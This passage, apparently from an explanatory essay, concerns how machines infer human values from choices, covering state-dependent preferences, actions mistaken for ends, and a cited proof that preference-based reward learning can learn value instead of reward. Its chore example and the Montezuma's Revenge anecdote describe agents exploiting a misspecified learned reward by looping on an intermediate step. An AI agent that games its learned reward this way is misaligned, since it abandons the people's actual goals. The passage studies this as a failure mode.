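Before lunch, the weight for food is 1.5 and the person chooses food 73 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 17 per cent. If the machine instead observes equal numbers of choices before and after lunch and still ignores hunger, it infers a weight of 0.9, which is wrong in both states. If the model includes hunger, the machine can recover both weights. It should then use the weights the person will have tomorrow to pack for tomorrow's hike.

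### Mistaking means for ends

A machine can make a similar mistake about actions people take for the sake of something else. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which has value because it leads to coffee but is almost certainly not rewarding in itself. A machine that observes someone grinding beans every morning might wrongly infer that they love grinding.

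*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how serious this error can be. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An AI assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that their choices depend only on the reward within each clip. But people may also count the reward they expect after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and each clip contains a single step, the method learns value instead of reward, apart from a constant, given enough suitable comparisons.

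Their main example has three states: a waiting state with no reward, a chore with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. Suppose the large reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a probability of 0.01. The agent then spends one step on the chore and one at the goal before returning to the waiting state, so a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99. The agent can also stay at the chore indefinitely. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the chore 5 instead of −1, because the chore leads to the goal.

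| Plan | Average learned reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep heading for the goal | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the chore | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the chore forever, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as learning a reward equivalent to (1 − w)r + wV, where r is the true reward, V is the value and w is above 0. They prove that, however small w is, the agent ends up stuck at the chore if the goal is rewarding enough and revisiting it is hard enough.

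The proof covers only this three-state example, but something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time, and never moves on to the longer periods needed for a cure.

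### What to record

A value-inference method should record the person's internal state with every choice, including when they last ate, drank and slept. It should keep a separate estimate for each need, so that a change in hunger doesn't alter its estimate of how much the person values company. It also needs people's stated goals and their beliefs about how to reach them. If Alice says she wants to be healthy and thinks vegetables will help, her choice of vegetables is much weaker evidence about her tastes.

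The machine should then test its explanation by changing one of these things. For example, it could offer Alice an ice cream that she knows is as healthy as the vegetables. If she switches, she was probably eating vegetables for her health. If she doesn't, she may like their taste, or eating them may have become a habit or an end in itself. To help decide between these explanations, the machine could ask her, and offer the choice again on another day when she is equally hungry. Until it can decide, it should keep all of them open and avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse.
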